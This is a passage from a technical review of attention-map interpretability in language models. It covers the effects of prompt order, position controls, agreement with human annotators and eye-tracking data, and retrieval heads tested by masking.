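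The researchers then kept the passage first and blocked attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is 12 points lower than with the passage last, where the options can't attend to it either, which suggests that the block did some other damage. The results for individual models, averaged here over the four question sets, show where:

| Model | Passage first | Passage first, attention blocked | Passage last |
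|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.6% | 61.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.0% | 27.4% | 57.9% |

In the Llama and Gemma models, blocking attention from the options to the passage had almost the same effect as moving the passage to the end, which is strong evidence that this attention explains the difference between the two layouts. The Qwen model's accuracy dropped almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Evidently, either the model used this attention for more than reading the passage, or blocking it disrupted the model in some other way.

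Restoring the path also gave mixed results. In prompts that put the passage last, Ok and Lee replaced the options' vectors in the middle and later layers with those from a run where the passage came first. This raised average accuracy by 6.0 points, to 60.5%. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models improved, several by more than 12 points, but the changes for the six Llama models ranged from −5.6 to +1.5 points. The blocking experiment gives the clearest result for Llama, while the restoring experiment works best for the other families.

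Repeating the options after the passage worked better, at 62.8%, and any user can do it. Reasoning step by step, which gives the model new tokens that can attend to everything before them, cut the gap between the two layouts from 14.7 to 7.5 points, and from 11.8 to 2.0 points in Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a closed model.

Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model that also reads from left to right, had a gap of 20.1 points on one set of questions, so the problem isn't specific to softmax attention. Dream, which generates text by a different method and lets tokens attend in both directions within a block, had almost no gap.

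The order of the question and passages also matters outside multiple choice. Ok and Lee gave ten models five passages, with the answer always in the first, and scored how well the words of each reply matched the correct answer. Scores were about 15 points higher when the question came after the passages than when it came before them.

The last token can put a lot of attention on a passage that comes after the options, although the passage hardly improves the answers, which is a problem for region studies. Ok and Lee also found that attention to the options rose from layer to layer when the passage came last and fell when it came first. Two maps of the same document are therefore comparable only if the question and options are in the same place in both.

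### Headings

Researchers can also treat part of a document differently during training and see whether attention changes. In *StructFormer*, Ponkshe, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) did this with headings. They started from Longformer, a BERT-type model in which most tokens attend only to nearby text, but selected "global" tokens can attend to the whole document and receive attention from all of it. They trained one copy on 100,000 scientific papers with the headings as global tokens, and another on the same papers with no global tokens.

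The researchers then marked important words near the headings in papers that neither model had seen. Average attention between headings and these words was more than 20% higher in the model trained with global headings. This average is stronger evidence than the paper's heat map, which shows only the last layer for one heading, "Introduction".

The design helps explain even the average, because it made headings global tokens, with a direct connection to the rest of the text. The average shows that the training took effect, not that an ordinary model uses headings as a guide to a document. The benefit was also small. On a test of finding the main entities in scientific papers, the F1 score rose from 0.318 to 0.342. Current Llama-type models have no such global tokens, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

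### Page images with structured text

Many contracts exist only as scans. A model that accepts images can read the scanned pages directly, and software can also extract the text and give it to the model along with the images. In *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the extracted text in LaTeX, a markup language that labels titles, tables and figures. They measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the page images with and without this structured text.

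Across 370 examples, the structured text reduced attention to the borders of the images and concentrated it on the main part of the page. In a separate heat map of one page with a survey chart, attention was scattered even over blank areas until the researchers added the text.

Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the structure. Their attention results, however, compare images alone with images plus structured text. Plain extracted text might have had the same effect, simply by telling the model what was on the page. The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B do include plain text:

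| Question set | Images only | With plain text | With structured text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench | 38.9% | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| LongDocURL | 19.7% | 39.9% | 22.1% |
| PaperTab | 16.3% | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| FetaTab | 50.8% | 55.7% | 57.5% |

Structured text did better than plain text on three of the four sets and far worse on LongDocURL. The LongDocURL result is odd, because each of the other three models in the study scored within about a point on that set with either kind of text. Structure may help with some documents, but these results don't show that it caused the change in attention.

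### Controls for position

A model may attend to a region because of its position rather than its content. The most direct way to test this is to move the region and keep everything else the same. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is a good example of this design, although it measures the probabilities that models state and not their attention. It puts the same piece of evidence in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth of ten slots and fills the others with identical neutral text in the same order. In several models, the evidence had more effect in the first slot. One of them responded just as strongly to evidence in the last slot, so comparing only the first and last slots would have shown no effect of position in that model.

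It also helps to report the worst position alongside the average, as *Make Position Uninformative* does for accuracy, because the average can be good even when results at one position are very poor. For a list of search results, where the order has no meaning, an easy first step is to shuffle the passages several times and average the maps.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' null query, which removes the question, a second control measures how much attention each position gets when the text there is irrelevant. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method that moves a dummy passage through every position, records the attention it receives at each one, and subtracts this baseline from the attention that real passages receive.

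Subtraction can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose a termination clause and a neutral paragraph of the same length take turns in two places in a contract:

| Text | Attention near the end | Attention in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Neutral paragraph | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Both the clause and the neutral paragraph get half as much attention in the middle of the document as near the end. Subtracting the neutral paragraph's attention from the clause's leaves 0.12 near the end and 0.06 in the middle, which would suggest that the clause's content matters half as much there. Dividing instead gives 4 in both places. If position adds a fixed amount to a head's scores before the softmax, it multiplies the resulting weights, so division is more accurate for that head. Averages over many heads won't follow either rule exactly, so it helps to publish the neutral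 paragraph's figures next to the map.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates the effect of position from the prompt itself and concludes that correcting for it isn't enough to sort documents by attention in a single pass.

The neutral text should also match the real text in length and formatting, since both affect attention. Using termination clauses from other contracts as the neutral text would test whether a model can pick the right clause from similar ones. Results on the maths problems in Zhang, Huang and colleagues' study suggest that this is often harder than finding a clause in unrelated prose.

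Shuffling is a poor control for a real contract because the contract's meaning depends partly on its order. A clause may refer to "the preceding section" or use a term defined earlier. A researcher can leave the contract intact and add neutral text before or after it. Adding text before the contract moves clause 14.2 further from the start of the prompt, and adding text between the contract and the question moves the clause further from the question, so the researcher can measure the two effects separately.

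## Comparisons with human readers and annotators

Researchers compare a model's attention with the parts of a text that people find important. They record how long readers look at each word, or ask experts to rate the sections of a document or highlight the passages that support an answer. They then score the same words or sections by the model's attention and measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

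### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which people and the model rank the regions. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of regions and $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of region $k$. Another measure, Hit@1, looks only at the top of the list. It is 1 if people and the model put the same region first and 0 if they don't, and researchers average it over many documents.

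Suppose a lawyer and two models rank four clauses by their importance to a question about termination:

| Clause | Lawyer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Notices | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Definitions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payment | 4 | 4 | 2 |

For model A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, but Hit@1 is 0 because the model put the wrong clause first. For model B, they add up to 8, so ρ is only 0.2, but Hit@1 is 1. Rank correlation gives the order of the unimportant clauses as much influence as the order of the important ones. It is also erratic when there are few regions, since with two it can only be 1 or −1.

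### Bug reports

*How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) compared models with software developers on 319 real bugs in Python and Java projects. Each model received a faulty function and the bug report, and had to write a patch for the function. Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 65% of the bugs, gpt-oss-20b 52% and Qwen3-32B 41%.

The paper calls its scores "attention", but they come from ablation. The researchers removed parts of the report and measured how much the patch changed. This method works even for closed models such as Claude, but it measures which text affected the patch, not the model's attention weights.

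The researchers scored whole sections by removing them in different combinations, having the model write a new patch each time, and comparing it with the original patch using CodeBLEU, a measure of how similar two programs are. They then used Kernel SHAP, a standard method for dividing an effect among several causes, to estimate how much each section matters on average across different combinations of the other sections.

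For example, suppose the description and the reproduction steps both name the error. Removing either one alone changes the patch by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model can still read the error in the other. Removing both changes it by 0.7. Each section has an effect of 0.1 when removed first and 0.6 when removed second, an average of 0.35. The researchers rescaled the sizes of these averages to add up to 100 within each report, so the two sections would get 50 each.

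In all three models, the bug description had a larger share in successful repairs than in failed ones. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved bug, the description would have the higher share for the solved bug about three times out of four. Information about software versions had a larger share in failed repairs, a difference that was clear in Claude and Qwen but not statistically significant in gpt-oss.

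Some of this could come from the rescaling. If a report contains only a description, the description gets a share of 100 whenever removing it has any effect. The 319 reports averaged only about 2.4 sections each, so the shares depend heavily on which other sections were present.

For a closer look at Qwen, the researchers removed one sentence group or piece of code at a time, and used a code model called UniXcoder to measure the change in the patch. They sorted the resulting heat maps into three patterns:

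- In 117 reports, several parts of the text affected the patch. This pattern was more common in successful repairs.
- In 138 reports, the effect was concentrated on one part. This was more common in failed repairs.
- In 64 reports, removing any single part changed nothing. This had no link to success.

The first two results held up after the researchers adjusted for each bug's difficulty, and gpt-oss showed the same tendencies on the 71 Java bugs. The third result is hard to interpret because removing one part at a time can't show whether the model wrote the patch from the faulty function alone or the report repeated the important information, as in the example above.

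### Agreement with developers

Four developers with at least five years' experience then annotated 25 reports each. They rated every section from 1 to 5 for its importance in fixing the bug, chose the two most important sections, and quoted the key phrases in them. To check consistency, the paper's first author annotated 40 of the reports again. The two sets of section ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82.

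Developers put the description in their top two for 79 of the 100 reports, compared with 61 for Qwen. They chose version information for 6, compared with 11 for Qwen. The study compares agreement in successful and failed repairs:

| Agreement between Qwen3-32B and developers | Successful repairs | Failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of sections | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Same top section (Hit@1) | 0.57 | 0.33 |
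| Shared sections in the top two (out of 2) | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| Share of the model's top 20 phrases that developers quoted | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Share of developers' phrases in the model's top 20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Agreement was higher in successful repairs on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant except the one for the top two sections. But even in successful repairs, the model's top section differed from the developer's 43% of the time, and its top 20 phrases covered only 13% of what the developers had quoted.

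The section figures are probably less informative than they look. The developers' top-two choices total 166 across 100 reports instead of 200, which suggests that about a third of the reports had only one section. In those reports, the model's top section matches the developer's whenever removing text has any effect. The phrase results don't have this problem, and they show the same difference between successful and failed repairs.

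One of Qwen's failed patches was for a bug in pytest, a testing tool. The developer marked the description and the test that showed the faulty behaviour, but version information had the most effect on the patch. Ehsani and colleagues conclude from such cases and the averages that misplaced attention is a key factor in failed repairs.

The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the two go together. A clearly written report could make it easier for the model both to fix the bug and to agree with the developer on the important parts. The paper's opening example fits this explanation. Two reports describe bugs in the same function of a plotting library, and the same change fixes both. GPT-4o-mini fixed the one whose report named the error and gave a reproducible example, but not the one whose report described the problem indirectly. A direct test would be to rewrite unclear reports,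 or highlight the developers' phrases in them, and see whether the model fixes more bugs.

How much agreement to expect also depends on the method. The researchers used ablation partly because earlier work had found it closer to human judgement than attention weights are. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six models with programmers who read short descriptions of programming tasks. All six consistently differed from the programmers in what they attended to, and in a user study the programmers often preferred maps made by altering the text. This preference is a good reason to use such maps for communicating with programmers, but it doesn't show that the maps are more faithful.

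### Reading times

Eye tracking gives a score for every word without asking readers what they think is important. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, showed people a question and then a passage of up to a few hundred words to read for the answer. The researchers recorded the total time readers spent looking at each word and compared these times with attention in BERT and two similar models, ALBERT and RoBERTa.

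Each model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so each word has 144 attention weights from the token that the model uses to score an answer. The researchers fitted a regression to predict reading time from these weights, then tested it on passages not used in the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual reading times was about 0.5 for models with only general language training. Further training on exam questions raised the correlation for questions about particular facts or causes, but not for questions about the passage as a whole, such as its theme.

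In another experiment, where people read the passages before seeing the question, the models trained on questions predicted reading times no better than the models with general training. This supports the researchers' view that the extra training made the models' attention more like that of people reading for the same purpose.

The journal, *eLife*, published the reviewers' comments with the article, and they raise several reservations:

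- The study set out to compare readers with the best way to distribute attention for the task, but it never derived a single such distribution. It fitted 144 coefficients to human data instead. Testing on separate passages guards against overfitting, but the regression still chooses whichever mixture of heads looks most human. When the researchers simply averaged all the heads, the correlation was 0.3.
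- Readers adapted to the type of question when they saw many of the same type in a row. Training the models separately on each type did not improve the predictions. Zou and colleagues suggest that they had too few questions, at 520 about details and 280 about whole passages.
- The first version used weak estimates of how common and how predictable each word is, which could have exaggerated what attention added. The researchers replaced them with better ones, including predictability scores from GPT-2, and got similar results.
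- The models differed from the simpler ones in the comparison in size, design and training data, so it was unclear which difference mattered.

To address the last point, the researchers tested untrained models with random parameters. Attention in these models still predicted reading times with a correlation of about 0.3.

Word length may be part of the reason. The researchers added up the weights of each word's tokens, which favours long words just as summed scores favour long clauses, and people also look longer at long words. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore possible without any understanding of the passage, and a study that reports only a trained model's correlation can't show how much of it comes from training.

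### Why eye-tracking results differ

Other studies have found much lower or much higher agreement, sometimes for the same model and the same sentences. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used gaze recordings of 12 people reading single sentences. They read sentences from film reviews to judge the sentiment, and sentences from Wikipedia to find a relation, such as where someone worked. Training BERT on either task did not significantly change how well its attention matched the readers' gaze.

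For 48 of the sentences, the recordings covered both ordinary reading and reading for a relation, which allows a direct comparison:

| Compared with human reading times | Ordinary reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, average of last-layer heads | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT trained on the task, average of last-layer heads | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
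| Rarity of each word | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The choice of measure affected the match with human reading far more than the training did. Attention flow, which traces information back through all the layers, matched ordinary reading almost as well as people's reading times for the two purposes matched each other (0.72). Each word's rarity, which doesn't depend on the sentence, matched nearly as well.

Differences between layers help explain why training seemed to matter in one study and not in the other. Zou and colleagues found that attention in early layers followed features such as word length and rarity. Attention in late layers followed relevance to the question, but only after training on questions. Their regression could give extra weight to the late heads that training had changed. Brandl and colleagues used attention flow, which is less sensitive to such changes because the narrowest link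 on each path limits the result. Their flow scores matched readers about equally well whether the flow started from an early, middle or late layer.

The tasks also differed. A reader answering exam questions about a passage may return to one particular line, and Zou and colleagues found that relevance to the question mainly affected how often people reread a word. A reader given a single sentence has much less to reread.

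Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, used recordings from the same collection to compare BERT with Llama 3.1-8B. They averaged the correlations over several measures of eye movement:

| Model and measure | Ordinary reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention in the first layer | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
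| BERT, gradients | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama, attention in the second layer | 0.40 | about 0.4 |
| Llama, attention flow | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama, gradients | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Attention flow was the best measure for BERT and the worst for Llama, so a study of one model can't show which measure is most like human reading. Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that BERT matches readers more closely because it learned to use context on both sides of a word, while Llama learned to predict the next word. They also note that Llama is more than 70 times larger, which could matter too.

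The scores themselves may also have put Llama at a disadvantage. The researchers scored each word by the attention it received from the other words. In a left-to-right model, that favours early words whatever they mean, because more words can attend to them, and people don't read that way. For flow, the researchers corrected for this bias, but they suspect the correction also weakened the signal.

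To check whether attention merely reflects simple properties of words, they then predicted eye movements from each word's length, frequency, predictability and grammatical role, and added the attention scores. Every measure improved the predictions for BERT, and ordinary attention and gradients improved them for Llama. Zou and colleagues got a similar result. After they removed the effects of word properties and page layout, attention predicted the remaining differences in reading time with a correlation of about 0.3, or 0.2 when they also removed the effect of relevance to the question. Some agreement therefore remains after these controls, but it is much weaker than the headline correlations.

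Even the layer that best matches human readers varies between studies of similar models. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. Most of the left-to-right models in that study, including Llama 3.1-8B, agreed most with readers in the middle and upper layers, whereas Mouratidi and Poesio found the highest agreement for Llama in the second layer. The two studies used different texts, tasks and scoring methods. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added up the weights of a word's tokens, which favours long words, while Mouratidi and Poesio took the largest weight. Both studies also chose the best of many layers after seeing the correlations, which makes agreement look higher than it would in a layer chosen beforehand.

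Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that extra training to follow instructions and give answers people like did not consistently make models' attention more like that of human readers. Llama 3.1's attention generally matched readers' more closely without this training. A model can therefore become better at a task while its attention becomes less like a human reader's.

Researchers have started to use other eye movements too. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) tests whether attention predicts how often readers jump back to earlier words. These jumps are a closer counterpart to attention in left-to-right models, which cannot attend to later words.

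### Evidence for medical codes

A long word can take longer to read without being important, so reading times are a less direct measure of importance than text that people highlight as evidence. For the MDACE dataset, professional medical coders marked the words in hospital records that justify each diagnosis or procedure code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compares the marked words with evidence extracted from RoBERTa-based models that assign codes to discharge summaries.

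AttInGrad scores each token by multiplying its attention weight by its gradient score, which estimates the token's effect on the prediction. If a full stop has an attention weight of 0.4 and a gradient score of 0.01, it scores 0.004. If "hypertension" has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient score of 0.2, it scores 0.02, five times as much as the full stop, although it received a quarter of the attention. Tokens that score above a set threshold count as the model's evidence.

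The test covered 61 discharge summaries and 586 codes. For about 80% of the codes, the best model's evidence included at least one word that the coders had marked. The model's evidence rarely matched the coders' exactly, often because the model marked the same diagnosis in several places. Two of the researchers read the cases with no overlap and judged that in about half of them the model's evidence had the same meaning as the coders', usually because the model had picked out another mention of the condition.

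These results can't show how well attention alone would have done. The best model was also trained on the coders' evidence, which pushed its attention towards the words they marked. A model without that training did almost as well, but the researchers still used the coders' evidence to set its threshold.

The best model assigned only 374 of the 586 codes, but its evidence overlapped with the coders' for about 470. For dozens of codes, then, the evidence must have included relevant words and would have looked sensible to a coder, even though the model failed to assign the code.

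The human evidence isn't a fixed standard either. One team of coders marked enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the evidence they could find. The first team's evidence should usually be part of the second's, but in the notes both teams read, this was true for only 55 of the 331 codes they had in common. A model that agreed perfectly with one team would therefore often disagree with the other.

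### Right answers by other routes

Some of the disagreements in medical coding suggest that the models and the coders use different evidence. For shingles, a model marked the drug acyclovir as well as the name of the disease. For high blood pressure, it marked "ACE", part of the name of a class of drugs that treat the condition. A drug can be a good clue to a diagnosis, but a coder can't use it as the main justification, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition.

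If a model assigned the shingles code because of the drug, a faithful map would highlight "acyclovir" and score poorly against the coders' evidence, while a map that highlighted "shingles" would score well but give the wrong reason. Improving agreement with people can therefore make a map less faithful, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that such agreement measures only plausibility. In program repair, Qwen's correct patch for one bug report depended almost entirely on a hint that a developer had left, so a faithful map would have agreed poorly with an annotator who marked the full description.

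Several studies have found attention maps that looked plausible to people but did not faithfully show which words influenced the model's output. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), researchers trained a model's attention to resemble human judgements, and people then judged it sensible 93.3% of the time. But finding the word that most influenced the output would have taken about 17 tries on average when checking words in order of attention, more than when checking them at random.

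Brandl and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They gave BERT the words of a sentence one at a time, starting with those a given method ranked highest, and measured how quickly it reached the correct answer. The most effective rankings came from two small models trained only for the task, but these rankings matched human reading times poorly because they put most of their weight on a few decisive words. Rankings based on attention flow were less effective but matched reading times much better. People also spread their reading time over many words, since they have to get through the sentence as well as answer the question.

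An explanation can be plausible even when it comes from a different model than the one being explained. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), language models found passages in patient notes to support given codes, and Gemini 2 Flash's were the most convincing. Such passages could help a coder check whether a code is right. But they can't show how another model chose the code, because Gemini had no access to that model's calculations.

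### Do the maps help people?

A map that isn't fully faithful might still help people decide when to trust a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people and a neural network that identifies birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's predictions. Five groups also saw heat maps of the photographs, made by a different method for each group, and three saw other kinds of explanation. Everyone then predicted which images the network would get right.

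The groups with heat maps made no better predictions than the group with no explanation. The maps also didn't help people tell which of three networks was the most reliable. Two of the other explanations improved people's predictions. One showed how much a concept such as stripes mattered to the network, and the other showed how an image would have to change for the network to give a different answer. People rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

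The paper's title is too broad, because the heat maps came from gradients and similar methods applied to an image network, not from a language model's attention weights. The study also had only about 20 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It does show that highlighting the important parts of an input isn't always enough to help people judge a model.

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts sorted research articles by type, such as randomized trials and systematic reviews, using a language model's predictions and attention weights. The model was accurate, but the experts did not find its attention weights particularly helpful. They preferred to see the weights as text brightness or background colour rather than as bars, although bars make exact values easier to compare. Readers may therefore be more likely to miss small differences between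 passages on the kinds of map they prefer.

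## Tests against passages labelled as evidence

Some sets of questions come with evidence passages, so researchers can check whether a model attended to the text containing the answer. They can also compare its attention on questions it answered correctly and on those it got wrong. A few well-chosen attention heads are very good at finding the evidence, but it is much less certain that a model which has found the evidence will answer correctly.

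### Heads that copy the answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "retrieval head" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to repeat a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. In one test, the hidden sentence described having a sandwich in Dolores Park as the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco.

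For each token the model wrote, they looked at where each head put its largest attention weight. A head counted as copying the token if that position was inside the needle and held the same token that the model was writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models they tested, 3–6% of the heads met this threshold, and roughly half to three-quarters never copied anything.

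Masking a retrieval head removes its contribution to the rest of the model, which helps show whether the head matters. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50% on the needle test. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. One Llama 2 model with its retrieval heads masked still answered fluently but incorrectly, recommending going to the beach.

Masking also lowered Mistral-7B's scores on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%. It hardly affected scores on general-knowledge and maths questions when the model answered directly, but clearly lowered them when the model reasoned step by step, which requires it to refer back to the question and its own earlier text.

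The copying score only finds heads that repeat text word for word. If a contract says "sixty days" and the model answers "two months", that answer adds nothing to any head's score.

### Heads that attend from the question

Zhang and colleagues removed this limitation by scoring each attention head on the share of the question's attention that falls on the evidence. They call this share the QRscore and the heads that score well QRHeads. The score doesn't depend on what the model writes, so they needed only questions with labelled passages. Seventy examples were enough, taken from LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks about facts from long chat histories.

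The choice of questions made little difference to which heads ranked highest. Zhang and colleagues listed the top 64 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B three times, using a separate sample of 128 questions each time. Any two lists for the same model had at least 50 heads in common.

The new heads were mostly different from the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Two random lists of 32 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about one, so the overlap is still larger than expected by chance.

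Masking the 32 new heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though researchers use the needle test to select those heads.

Timing may be part of the explanation. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked heads in models that read both text and images. Masking the heads from the start of the prompt hurt performance far more than masking them only while the model wrote its answer. Much of the search for evidence therefore seems to happen while the model reads the document and the question, but the copying score covers only the answer.

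### How often the heads find the passage

Zhang and colleagues then used the selected heads to search the chat histories for the remaining LongMemEval questions. They ranked the messages in each history by the attention from these heads and measured recall at ten, the share of relevant messages that appeared in the top ten. They compared this with Chen and colleagues' method, which uses all the heads. Both methods subtract the attention each message receives from a null query.

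| Model | All heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.2% | 88.3% |

Contriever, a standard search model, reached 79.2% on the same questions. The selected heads scored higher in all three models, even though the examples used to choose them could each be answered from one message and the test questions required several.

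The average over all heads got much worse in the largest model. This may be because the 70-billion-parameter model has five times as many heads as the 8-billion one, so a few good heads count for less in the average. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a map averaged over every head of a large model may miss evidence that some of its heads find easily.

Another comparison separates the effect of the scoring method from that of the examples. It uses a shorter list of results, so recall is lower:

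| Heads used for the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Top heads by copying, from needle tests | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| Top heads by QRscore, from needle tests | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Top heads by QRscore, from LongMemEval | 85.6% | 83.2% |

In Qwen, most of the improvement over the copying heads came from the new score. In Llama, the score and the more realistic examples contributed about equally.

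In Llama, sixteen heads picked at random did slightly better than an ordinary keyword search, which found 57.5%. Many heads must therefore respond to relevance to some degree, and the selected ones are the best at it.

### What the later versions changed

A fixed list of heads describes only their average behaviour. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical token, but 238 different heads copied at some point. Of the heads that copied at either of two neighbouring tokens, only about 28% copied at both. A map based on the usual top 20 heads could therefore leave out many of the heads that copied a particular word, such as "sixty".

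Lin and colleagues then ran the model twice for each token, once to identify the heads that were copying and again with those heads masked. This hurt performance on the needle test far more than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list. Some difference was likely anyway, because they chose the heads after seeing which ones attended to the token the model was about to write. A stricter test would predict the active heads beforehand. That may be possible, since the researchers could predict them fairly accurately from the model's final vector at the same step.

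Other successors train the heads. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, selected 16 heads in Qwen3-4B, then trained the model so that those heads gave relevant passages more weight than irrelevant ones. The share of relevant passages ranked in the top ten, averaged over four question sets, rose from 67.6% to 72.1%. *Re³Rank*, which measures attention from the model's written reasoning, needs only two heads. Averaged over nine benchmarks, it placed 3.3 percentage points more of the relevant passages in its top three results than the 16-head system did. These gains are useful for a search engine, but training changes the model's attention, so the resulting maps no longer show where the original model attended.

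*DySCO* (2026) uses QRHeads for a different purpose, to adjust a model's attention while it writes.

Choosing heads by how much they attend to evidence can select heads that simply favour the part of the document where the evidence happens to be. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the evidence with a passage of the same length from another document and chose the eight heads whose attention to that place fell most. The attention of a head that responds only to position shouldn't change. This method needed 90 labelled examples, taken from documents with text and images, and consistently beat selection by attention alone.

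The method, described as causal mediation analysis, shows that the content of the passage affects the head's attention. It doesn't show that the head's attention affects the answer, because the score doesn't measure whether the answer changes.

### Stronger masking tests

Li, Wang and colleagues did measure the effect on answers, in long documents that contain pictures and in sets of slides. They chose heads by their attention from the question to the evidence, with a null query subtracted, and masked them in Qwen3-VL-8B:

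| Heads masked | Long documents | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 71.2% |
| Random heads | 32.2% | 52.6% |
| Selected heads | 5.7% | 8.9% |

Masking random heads lowered performance by 16 points on the documents and nearly 19 on the slides, so some of the drop from masking the selected heads probably comes from general disruption rather than a failure to find the evidence. In a more precise test on hidden needles, the researchers left the heads working but blocked the paths from the evidence to the question and the answer. Performance still dropped substantially, which is better evidence that these heads carry information from the relevant passage.

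The heads also matter for tasks that don't require finding a passage in a long document. Masking them lowered accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems about images by an average of 24.3 points, and by 38.8 points when the model reasoned step by step.

These results come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images, but many of its heads come from an earlier text-only model, Qwen3-8B. Of the 58 heads best at finding text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the best in Qwen3-8B.

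A short list of heads also matters more in some models than in others. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers to the ones they gave with their retrieval heads masked. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a set of tasks with 128,000-token inputs from 46.4 to 48.7, while the same training with random heads masked raised it to only 47.0. Qwen3-8B's score rose less, from 44.7 to 45.6, and masking random heads raised it slightly more, to 45.9. They found that copying is spread over more heads in Qwen3, so a map of the top few heads is likely to leave out more of the copying in Qwen3 than in Llama.

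### Wrong answers with the evidence in view

If a model's best heads all attend most strongly to clause 14.2, which says sixty days, but the model answers "thirty days", the map passes the search test even though the answer is wrong. Several studies suggest that such cases are common.

*SelfElicit* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025), the main study on ordinary text, measured attention just before a model wrote the first token of its answer, averaged over the heads in each layer. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually combine facts from two articles, the deeper layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models gave far more attention per token to the evidence than to the rest of the text, whether the answer was right or wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, the second half of the layers ranked an evidence sentence above a non-evidence sentence about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the first half.

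The researchers then put markers around the sentences that had received the most attention, told the model that the marked text was important, and asked the same question again. Llama-3.1-8B's score on HotpotQA rose from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the entire text raised it to only 60.7%, so the extra instruction explains little of the improvement.

In one example, the model had to name the South Australian city that includes the suburb the cricketer Walter Giffen came from. It first answered "Norwood", which is the suburb. It had also attended strongly to the sentence that says Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide, and when that sentence was marked, the model answered "Adelaide".

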